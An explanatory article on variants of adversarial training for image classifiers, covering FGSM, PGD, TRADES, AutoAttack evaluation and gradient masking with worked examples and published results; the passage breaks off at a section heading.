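# Variants of adversarial training: which examples to train on, how to search for them, and how many attack steps to take

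## Adversarial examples and the problem that adversarial training solves

Adversarial training is a way to train neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that small malicious changes to an input do not change the output. An attack algorithm alters the training inputs within a fixed limit, and the network learns the correct labels for the altered inputs. The attack has to run again at every update because each update changes the weights, and the old alterations may no longer cause errors.

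In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that image classifiers mislabel pictures almost identical to ones they label correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a fast method of producing such pictures and trained networks on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this training as a single optimisation problem, and most later variants start from their formulation.

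### What a classifier computes

A network takes an image as a list of numbers. For CIFAR-10, the dataset behind most results in this field, the list holds 3,072 of them: 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. From these the network computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

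p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With logits of 2, 1 and −1 for cat, dog and frog, the probabilities are roughly 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where y is the true class. The loss is 0.35 if the picture shows a cat and 1.35 if it shows a dog.

Ordinary training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. The same method can compute how the loss changes with each input value while the weights stay fixed. The result, called the input gradient, has one number per pixel value and takes one forward and one backward pass through the network to compute. An attacker who has the network's weights (the "white-box" setting) can use this gradient to decide which pixels to brighten and which to darken.

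CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images, at the same size, in 100 classes. Tiny-ImageNet has 64 × 64 pixel images in 200 classes, and ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. MNIST is an older and much easier dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

### The perturbation budget

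An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the model gets it wrong. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. For images, it is usually the most that any pixel value may increase or decrease, and all the pixels may change at once. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, or about 3% of the range, and 0.3 on MNIST, roughly ten times as much. A person can still read an MNIST digit after changes this large because its pixels are nearly all black or white.

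Perturbations within budgets of this size can make an undefended network misclassify most images. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had 99.2% accuracy on ordinary test images, but one gradient step at ε = 0.3 cut it to 6.4%. Networks can also make these errors with high confidence. In an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues at ε = 0.25, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%.

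### The min-max problem

Write θ for the weights, x for an input, y for its label, δ for the change and L for the loss. Mądry and colleagues define the goal as

min over θ of E_(x,y) [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the data, and |δ| ≤ ε means that no entry of δ exceeds the budget. The inner maximisation is the attack: for one image and fixed weights, find the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training: choose weights for which even that highest loss is low. In practice the average runs over the training set, and the weight update uses the loss on whatever inputs the attack found.

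If the true inner maximum is low for an image, no allowed change can fool the network on it. But no practical method is guaranteed to find that maximum in a deep network, so every attack returns a lower bound, and training reduces that bound. When the attack is weak, the bound can fall to nearly zero while the true maximum stays high.

So the variants differ mainly in how they run the inner search, and three choices separate them.

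- **What the search maximises.** It can maximise the loss against the true label, which gives the worst-case example. TRADES, a method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, looks for the most-divergent example instead: the allowed input whose predicted probabilities lie furthest from those on the clean input, as measured by a quantity called KL divergence. The true label plays no part in that search.
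- **Where it starts and how it moves.** A search can begin at the clean image or at a random point within the budget. It can jump the full distance at once, or take short steps and correct its direction as it goes.
- **How many steps it takes.** Each step costs another forward and backward computation, so a ten-step attack makes up most of the bill for training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, argued that one step from a random start is enough, which is the claim that makes this choice controversial.

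### One gradient step, and when it is exact

The cheapest search is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ L is the input gradient, and the sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Every pixel value therefore moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

For example, suppose a model with two inputs computes the score 3·x₁ − 2·x₂ − 0.2 and predicts the positive class when the score is positive. The point x = (1, 1), whose true class is positive, has a score of 3 − 2 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the model classifies it correctly. Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to ε = 0.2. The loss rises as the score falls, so the attacker lowers x₁, which has a positive weight, and raises x₂, which has a negative one. This lowers the score by 0.2 · (3 + 2) = 1.0. The new point, (0.8, 1.2), has a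 score of 2.4 − 2.4 − 0.2 = −0.2, so the model predicts the negative class.

FGSM lands on exactly this point, and no other allowed point lowers the score more. A linear score has the same slope everywhere, so the best direction at the start of the step is still the best at the end. In general, the largest possible drop is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of inputs even when each weight is tiny. With 3,072 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.01, a budget of 8/255 can lower the score by about 0.96. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its upward and downward effects mostly cancel.

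Goodfellow and colleagues thought this also explained adversarial examples in deep networks, which they considered "too linear" to resist them. There is fairly direct evidence against the strong version of that idea. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear inside each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced these regions along straight lines and found that an image and its FGSM example lie in different ones, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random direction. One step evidently still fools an undefended network most of the time, but it isn't guaranteed to find the maximum loss.

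A network's measured robustness depends on how well the attack searches. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against a multi-step attack, PGD (projected gradient descent, which repeats small gradient-sign steps and returns to the allowed set after each). Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD, and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The weights and the budget were the same for all three attacks, so the ten-point spread between them comes from the search alone. At smaller budgets the gap can close, because the loss near the image is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD reach similar points.

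### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a trained network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget, and the figure is nearly meaningless unless both are stated. The three figures above show how robust accuracy depends on the attack. The budget matters at least as much. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that multi-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 gave a robust accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255 and 22.29% at 16/255.

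A measured robust accuracy is also only an upper bound, since a better attack may exist. The common way to tighten the bound is PGD with restarts, which runs the attack again from other random points within the budget and counts an image as misclassified if any run succeeds. Restarts can lower the measured accuracy more than extra steps do. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that one CIFAR-10 network scored 57.4% under the standard attack, 57.2% under an attack with 100 steps and no restarts, and 52.9% with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, though the last figure comes from a subset of 1,000 test images.

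Researchers used to choose these settings themselves, which could make their defenses look stronger than they were. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addressed this with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss based on differences between logits. FAB searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's answer. Square Attack uses random search instead of gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

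Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. One defence's accuracy fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. A PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues had 44.04% robust accuracy, not far below the earlier result under twenty-step PGD.

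### Gradient masking

The worst of these overestimates usually come from gradient masking, in which a model appears robust because its gradients mislead the attack, even though adversarial examples still exist.

It can happen through arithmetic alone. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 leaves the predicted class the same for every possible image, so the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the cat picture's logits of 2, 1 and −1 become 2,000, 1,000 and −1,000, and the computer rounds the probability of "cat" to exactly 1. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are then both zero, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network in nearly this state. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.67% under their PGD variant on the cross-entropy loss, but only 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. Dividing the logits by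 a constant made the cross-entropy attack work much better.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common this was. They examined nine defences from one year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. PGD training was one of the two that held up. The paper also lists symptoms that anyone can test for:

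- a one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one;
- an attack without access to gradients beats one that has them;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate, or an unlimited one does not bring it to 100%.

The budget test can reveal some errors without running an attack. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. Any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the figure could only reflect a weak attack, and the paper had tested only against FGSM. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still lists masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and then breaks.

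### Where the scores stand, and what else goes into them

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, in case AutoAttack misses a weakness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 98 CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench lists at 8/255. The most robust of them has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images. Part of that gap in clean accuracy comes from different network designs. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the robust models had clean accuracy 7.59 percentage points lower on average.

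The right target for robust accuracy may not be 100%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% under AutoAttack, then showed people the altered images that had fooled their network. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, so a person would be marked wrong on them too. The pixel budget only roughly measures whether an image looks the same to a human, and at 8/255 on tiny images it sometimes allows changes that a human would notice.

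Much besides the inner search affects a score. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten attack steps and the TRADES loss, but also up to 300 million synthetic training images and weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses it as the final model. At each update they keep 99.5% of the old average and mix in 0.5% of the current weights, so the final model reflects roughly the last few hundred updates and the fluctuations from single steps largely cancel. Weight averaging needs no extra attack steps and works with any of the variants. If a paper adds it to a new method but not to the old method used for comparison, the result combines the effects of both changes.

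## Multi-step PGD training

FGSM computes the gradient once and takes a single step as large as the perturbation limit allows. PGD training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, instead takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. The network then trains on the final perturbed example.

### One training update

An update begins with a batch of training images and their labels. For each image, the attack draws a random change δ₀ whose entries lie anywhere between −ε and ε. It computes the input gradient at the shifted image x + δ₀ and moves every pixel value by a small fixed amount α, the step size, in the direction that raises the loss. Some values may now lie outside the budget, so a projection Π returns each of them to the nearest allowed value. The attack repeats these operations k times:

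δ_(t+1) = Π[ δ_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ_t, y)) ]

With a per-pixel limit, the projection clips each pixel to its allowed range. For example, a pixel with the value 100 on the 0–255 scale and a budget of 8 must stay between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 105, two upward steps of size 2 take it to 107 and then to 109, and the projection sets it back to 108. If the gradient for that pixel then changes sign because other pixels have moved, the next step takes it down to 106.

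The weights stay fixed during the search. After the last step, the network takes an ordinary training step on the altered image with the original label, where η is the learning rate:

θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ_k, y)

The clean image does not enter this loss at all. In pseudocode, the whole procedure is:

```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    δ ← random values between −ε and ε
    clip δ so that x + δ is a valid image
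    repeat k times:
        g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the input
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
        clip δ to the range from −ε to ε
        clip δ so that x + δ is a valid image
    h ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
    θ ← θ − η · h
```

With k = 7, the search takes seven passes and the weight update takes an eighth.

The step size and the number of steps together determine how far the search can move. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10, so each pixel can move by at most 14. The budget runs from −8 to 8, a width of 16, so a pixel that starts at one edge can't quite reach the other. This limit matters less because the attack draws a new starting point each time the image comes up again in training. Mądry and colleagues gave these new starting points as their reason for not restarting the search several times within a batch.

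### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an image has a single pixel, the budget is 8, and changing the pixel by δ gives a loss of 6δ − δ². The loss is 0 for the clean image and peaks at 9 when δ = 3. Its gradient, 6 − 2δ, is positive when δ is less than 3 and negative when δ is greater.

| Search | Points visited | Loss at the end |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from 0 | 0, 8 | −16 |
| PGD from 0, α = 2 | 0, 2, 4, 2, 4, … | 8 |
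| PGD from −5, α = 2 | −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 | 9 |
| PGD from 0, α = 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 9 |

The gradient at 0 points right, so FGSM jumps to the right edge of the budget. The loss there is lower than on the clean image, so the network trains on an easier input than the original. PGD with steps of 2 turns back once it passes the peak. It keeps moving back and forth because the sign function discards the size of the gradient, which makes every step the same length, but it stays within one unit of the maximum. A better starting point or a smaller step reaches the peak exactly.

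A smaller step needs more repetitions to cover the same distance. A real network's loss has several peaks, so the starting point also affects which one the search climbs.

### Why the weight gradient is usable

The weight update treats δ_k as a constant. At first sight this looks wrong, because new weights also change which δ is the worst one. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, says when the shortcut is exact. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss over all allowed changes. If a single change δ* attains that maximum, and the loss gradient with respect to θ exists and varies continuously with θ and δ, then

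∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

To see why in the one-dimensional example, let the loss depend on one weight, L = 2θδ − δ², which equals the earlier 6δ − δ² when θ = 3. For weights within the budget, the maximum lies at δ = θ and equals θ², so its slope in θ is 2θ, or 6 at θ = 3. The shortcut holds δ at 3 and differentiates 2θδ − δ² with respect to θ, which gives 2δ, also 6. Changing θ also moves the maximiser, but this has no first-order effect on the loss because the loss is flat in δ at its peak.

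In the example, PGD stopped at δ = 2 or 4 instead of 3. The shortcut gives slopes of 4 and 8 at those points, which have the wrong size but the right sign, so a small update still lowers the worst-case loss. If a much worse search ended at δ = −1, the slope would be −2 and the update would raise the worst-case loss.

Real networks break the theorem's assumptions in at least two ways, both of which Mądry and colleagues acknowledged. First, most networks contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the loss has a kink wherever a unit switches on. They argued that these kinks take up no volume and that training should never land exactly on one. Second, PGD finds only a local maximum, so they applied the theorem to a smaller region in which that maximum is the highest point. The update then makes progress against that adversarial example,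 but the argument does not guarantee progress against others elsewhere in the budget. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) accepts that the theorem "does not strictly apply" and relies instead on the method's good empirical record.

A third gap went unnoticed for longer. Mądry and colleagues had derived the corollary that, even if several changes to the input tie for the highest loss, a step against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. Cevher presents the counterexample in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, a lecture on this line of work. The loss is θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ ties. At δ = 1, the gradient with respect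 to θ is 1, so a step against it makes θ negative and increases |θ|, however small the step.

Ties can also send the update in the wrong direction where the worst-case loss could still be lowered, unlike in that example, where |θ| is already at its minimum and the harm looks slight. Suppose two changes to an image tie for the highest loss, and the loss gradients with respect to two weights are (2, 1) at the first change and (−1, 1) at the second. A small step against the first gradient lowers the first loss at a rate of 5 but raises the second at a rate of 1, so the worst-case loss rises. A small step along (0, −1) would have lowered both losses.

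Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction, a method that uses several adversarial examples per image to approximate the steepest direction of this second kind. On CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster than PGD training, but they claim this only for the early stages of training, in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a common layer that rescales activations using statistics of the batch). PGD training still did better in networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory can't explain why.

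The theorem therefore motivates the update more than it justifies it, and the evidence for the update is mainly experimental. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial training examples fall steadily throughout training. Theory doesn't guarantee this decrease. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that if the attacker and classifier take turns playing their best response, the process may never converge, even for a linear classifier for which a robust solution exists. Their result doesn't directly apply to PGD training, which takes one small weight step per attack instead of a full best response.

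### Many maxima with similar losses

PGD may stop at a low local maximum of the loss instead of a high one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues took five images from each of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each image, and ran every search until the loss stopped rising. They did this on both ordinarily trained and PGD-trained networks.

The searches ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the changes were nearly at right angles to one another. The loss dipped between end points, so they were distinct peaks, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point. For each image, the final losses still fell in a narrow range without outliers, and they were much lower on the PGD-trained network.

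From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only input gradients would find much higher maxima than PGD. A network robust to PGD would then be robust to all such "first-order" attacks. They allowed that isolated, much higher maxima might exist, but thought these would be hard to find with gradient methods.

Ten images is a small sample, and 100,000 runs of PGD don't rule out worse examples that PGD cannot find. Runs that reach similar losses can also differ in whether the network misclassifies the image, because even a narrow range of losses can include the point where the prediction changes. For example, the same paper's PGD-trained MNIST network had 93.2% accuracy under 40-step PGD with one start, but 90.4% with twenty.

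### The 2017 results

Mądry and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST using PGD with 40 steps of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. It classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, compared with ordinary training of the same network design, PGD training lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3% and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 3.5% to 45.8%.

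They also tested attackers who don't have the network's weights and craft adversarial examples on a substitute. The CIFAR-10 network kept 64.2% accuracy against PGD examples from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% against examples from a copy trained without adversarial examples.

The MNIST network was small enough to inspect, and only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer did anything. Each of these had a single non-zero weight and output zero for any pixel below a certain brightness, so an attacker couldn't influence it through a pixel that stayed below that threshold after the largest allowed change. This is a sensible defence for black-and-white digits but much less useful for photographs. Mądry and colleagues tried building the same features in by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

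### Networks that are too small

Robust classification needs a larger network than ordinary classification because the boundary between classes has to bend more to avoid the boxes of allowed changes around the training images. A simpler boundary may separate the images themselves but still cut through the boxes.

Mądry and colleagues began with a tiny MNIST network, with two filters in its first convolutional layer, four in its second and a hidden layer of 64 units, and kept doubling its size. The small networks learned to classify digits under ordinary training, but under PGD training they gave the same class for every image. Training with FGSM instead of PGD at these large perturbation budgets failed in a different way, which is discussed under one-step training.

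The collapse is a reasonable solution to the min-max problem, although it produces a useless classifier. If a network ignores its input, no change to the image can affect its output. If it gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, its loss is −log 0.1, about 2.30, on every image, attacked or not. A network without the capacity to bring its average worst-case loss below 2.30 does better by ignoring the image.

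The loss on attacked training images fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used PGD to train a standard residual network and a version ten times as wide. The wider network was more accurate on clean images, 87.3% against 79.4%, but only slightly more accurate under twenty-step PGD, 45.8% against 43.7%. Width alone was evidently not enough to close the gap between clean and robust accuracy on this dataset.

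### Later attacks on PGD-trained networks

AutoAttack was a harder test of the first-order conjecture. Croce and Hein ran it on the networks that Mądry and colleagues had released. After three years of improvements in attacks, robust accuracy was three points below the published figure for the CIFAR-10 network (44.04%, down from 47.04%) and about one point below for the MNIST network (88.50%, down from 89.62%).

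The most effective attacks differed between the two networks, though. On CIFAR-10, the gradient attacks caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy, and the gradient-free Square Attack left accuracy at 53.10%. On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest of the four, reducing accuracy to 88.56%, while neither PGD variant brought it below 90.57%. The MNIST result doesn't refute the conjecture, which covers only attacks that use gradients, but it shows that a first-order attack is not always the strongest available. A gradient-free attack outperforming gradient attacks is also a symptom of gradient masking, though a mild one here. The threshold filters probably contribute, since the gradient through them is exactly zero wherever a pixel is below the threshold.

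Part of AutoAttack's advantage comes from how it sets the step size. Its version of PGD, APGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then restarts from the best point so far. In the one-dimensional example, PGD with steps of 2 alternated between 2 and 4. Halving the step to 1 and restarting from 2 would take it to the peak at 3. On the CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, APGD reached a higher cross-entropy loss than PGD with momentum at any of seven fixed step sizes, even when the fixed-step runs had 1,000 steps. Gradient-based search can therefore find slightly higher losses than the plateaus that fixed-step PGD reaches.

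*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) attacked a robust CIFAR-10 network with a method from outside the PGD family, a general-purpose constrained solver that builds up an estimate of the loss's curvature. APGD with two different losses left the network with 67.33% accuracy at a budget of 0.03. Adding every adversarial example that the solver found lowered this only to 67.26%. The conjecture has held up fairly well as a narrow claim about gradient attacks on adversarially trained networks.

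### Which loss the attack should raise

The larger gains in attack strength since 2017 have come from changing the loss that the attack maximises. In Croce and Hein's comparison on the 43 deterministic models trained against per-pixel attacks, average robust accuracy was 54.00% under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, and 49.46% and 48.53% with two other losses. Switching from the best fixed-step PGD to APGD lowered accuracy by less than two points for any of the three losses. Models with masked gradients account for some of the difference between losses, but the choice of loss matters on well-trained networks too.

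The cross-entropy loss is an imperfect target because it depends only on the probability of the true class, not on whether another class has a higher one. Suppose the attack can choose between two altered images of a cat. On the first, the network gives probabilities of 34% for cat, 33% for dog and 33% for frog. On the second, it gives 45% for cat, 50% for dog and 5% for frog. The first has the higher loss, 1.08 against 0.80, but only the second is an adversarial example, because the network still classifies the first as a cat.

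The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner introduced, removes this problem. It is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class,

margin = max_(i≠y) z_i − z_y

and it is positive exactly when the network is wrong. But it still depends on the scale of the logits, so a network that inflates them can still upset the attack. Croce and Hein therefore divided it by another difference of logits, which gives the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

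DLR = −(z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits. For a cat picture with logits of 2, 1 and −1 for cat, dog and frog, the margin is −1 and the DLR loss is −1/3. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 changes the margin to −1,000 and leaves the DLR loss at −1/3.

A targeted attack tries to make the network classify an image as one chosen wrong class. AutoAttack tries nine target classes per image, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, this lowered accuracy to 44.28%, compared with 46.03% under the untargeted DLR attack. On some weaker defences, the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The drawback is that each image needs nine searches.

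*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) got nearly the same result from a single search. Its attack uses cross-entropy in APGD's initialisation phase and the DLR loss in the main search. In the stronger version, the first few steps also push each image away from its tenth most likely class, until the choice of that class stabilises. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 for networks with the same architecture. SVHN is a ten-class dataset of house-number digits.

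| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Cross-entropy | DLR | Hybrid | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.44% | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
| SVHN | 95.56% | 68.27% | 66.21% | 64.72% | 64.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.58% | 44.06% | 39.59% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 65.19% | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.40% | 31.28% |

On CIFAR-10, the hybrid took 275 seconds and the targeted attack took 1,938. Reversing the hybrid's order, so that DLR came before cross-entropy, made it weaker than DLR alone on every dataset in the table. The CIFAR-10 networks in the table are also more robust than Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, keeping more than 67% accuracy under a stronger attack than the one that reduced its accuracy to 45.8%.

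The cross-entropy attack misses three points' worth of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and about six on Tiny-ImageNet. It makes sense for the gap to grow somewhat with the number of classes, because the range of losses that don't determine whether the attack has succeeded also grows. A network can be wrong once the true class's probability falls below 50%, a loss of 0.69, but it is certain to be wrong only once that probability falls below one divided by the number of classes. That happens at a loss of 2.30 with ten classes and 5.30 with 200. The number of classes can't fully explain the gap, though, because SVHN also has ten classes and its gap is more than four points.

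These attacks all test finished networks, but Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024) argued in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that PGD training should use such losses too. Training aims to reduce errors, and minimising cross-entropy serves that aim because a loss below 0.69 on an image rules out an error there. Maximising cross-entropy is less suitable for the attack, since a higher loss need not bring an error any closer. Their attack instead maximises the margin for each wrong class in turn and keeps the best result, and the weight update still minimises the cross-entropy loss on that result.

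According to Cevher, training with ten steps of this attack on CIFAR-10 avoided robust overfitting, the gradual fall in test robustness late in training. The supporting learning curves show robustness to twenty-step PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack. The method as formulated also runs a separate search for each wrong class, which means nine searches per training image on CIFAR-10.

*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, by Mianjy and Arora, proves that the PGD search converges when the attack uses a modified loss. Nobody has shown this for the usual loss, cross-entropy, in deep networks. For two classes, let m be the true class's lead over the other class, which is negative if the network is wrong. Cross-entropy is then log(1 + e^(−m)), which is nearly flat when m is large, so the attack gets almost no gradient on images that the network classifies correctly and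 confidently. Mianjy and Arora reflect this curve about the origin to get −log(1 + e^m), which is steep when m is large and lies below the error count instead of above it. Their proof covers two-layer networks, and their guarantee for the whole training process also assumes that a straight boundary can separate the classes.

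## Worst-case and most-divergent examples

The attacks described so far all use the true label. TRADES instead searches for the most-divergent example, the one that moves the prediction furthest from the clean image's in any direction, and uses the label only in a separate loss on the clean image. Training therefore aims both to classify the clean image correctly and to give every image within the budget the same prediction as the clean one.

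### KL divergence

KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures how far a set of probabilities q lies from another set p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a network gives a picture probabilities of 70% for cat, 26% for dog and 4% for frog, and an attack changes these to 50%, 46% and 4%. The divergence is 0.70 · log(0.70/0.50) + 0.26 · log(0.26/0.46) + 0, or about 0.087. Swapping the two sets gives about 0.094, so the order matters.

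If the network's prediction p on the clean image puts all its probability on the true class y, the divergence reduces to −log q_y, the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Searching for the most-divergent example is then the same as searching for the worst-case example. The two searches can differ only when the network is unsure or wrong about the clean image.

### Virtual adversarial training

The search without labels comes from semi-supervised learning, where only some of the training images have labels. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) finds the small change to each image that moves the network's prediction furthest in KL divergence, and adds that divergence to the training loss. The network's own prediction on the clean image serves as a "virtual" label, so the method also works on unlabelled images. The aim was to improve accuracy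 on ordinary test images by making the network more robust.

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), the longer version of the work, minimises the usual loss on the labelled images plus α times the average divergence over all images. It keeps α at 1 in every experiment and tunes only the size of the budget. It treats the clean prediction as a constant during the weight update, so the penalty moves the prediction on the altered image toward the clean one, not the reverse.

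Their search relies on the shape of the divergence near the clean image. As *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) sets out, the divergence has its minimum, zero, where the change r is zero. Its value and slope both vanish there, which leaves only the curvature:

KL ≈ ½ rᵀHr

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The divergence rises fastest along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. Miyato and colleagues approximate this direction with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by H until the fastest-growing component dominates. They don't need to compute H itself, because gradients give the product directly. The whole method costs at most three times as much as ordinary training.

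TRADES also searches without labels, but it takes several gradient-sign steps and, in its main experiments, limits how much each pixel can change. Virtual adversarial training instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change.

### Clean error plus boundary error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, arrived at TRADES by splitting robust error into two parts. Robust error is the share of images for which some allowed change, including no change at all, produces a wrong prediction. This can happen in two ways. Either the network already misclassifies the clean image, or it classifies the clean image correctly but some other image within the budget gets a different class. No image belongs to both groups, so

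robust error = clean error + boundary error

where boundary error is the share of images in the second group. The name refers to the decision boundary between classes, which passes within the budget of each of those images. For example, the wider PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust error of 54.2% under twenty-step PGD, which consists of 12.7% clean error and 41.5% boundary error.

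PGD training lowers the sum. Zhang and colleagues wanted to weight its parts separately, because lowering one can raise the other. They show this with a toy distribution in which each input is a single number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They divide this interval into stripes of width ε and alternate the labels, starting with negative.

| Classifier | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
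|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stripes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always predicts "positive" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The classifier that follows the stripes labels every clean input correctly, but every point lies within ε of the next stripe, so an attack always succeeds. The constant classifier is wrong on half of the inputs, and attacks cannot increase its error. No classifier has a lower robust error, because to be robustly correct at a point x, it must give the same class to x + ε, which lies in the next stripe and has the opposite label. A classifier can therefore be robustly correct on at most one point of each such pair.

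The toy example depends on a perturbation budget large enough to change the true label. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) objected that perturbations to images are supposed to be too small for a person to notice. A person can therefore classify images without trading accuracy for robustness, so the toy distribution can't explain why trained networks face that trade-off. They attribute the trade-off to limited data. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean error between PGD training and ordinary training shrank as they added labelled images.

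They also show how correctly labelled extra data can raise clean error. Suppose a linear model has true weights (1, 0, 0) and one training input, (0, 0, 1). The smallest weights that fit this input are (0, 0, 0), where only the first weight is wrong, by 1. Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 1, changes the smallest weights that fit the data to (½, ½, 0). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is wrong by ½. If test inputs vary much more in their second coordinate than in their first, clean error goes up.

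This seems to be the better account of natural images, whose classes don't alternate at the scale of the perturbation budget. The decomposition still holds, since it applies to any classifier and any distribution.

### The upper bound

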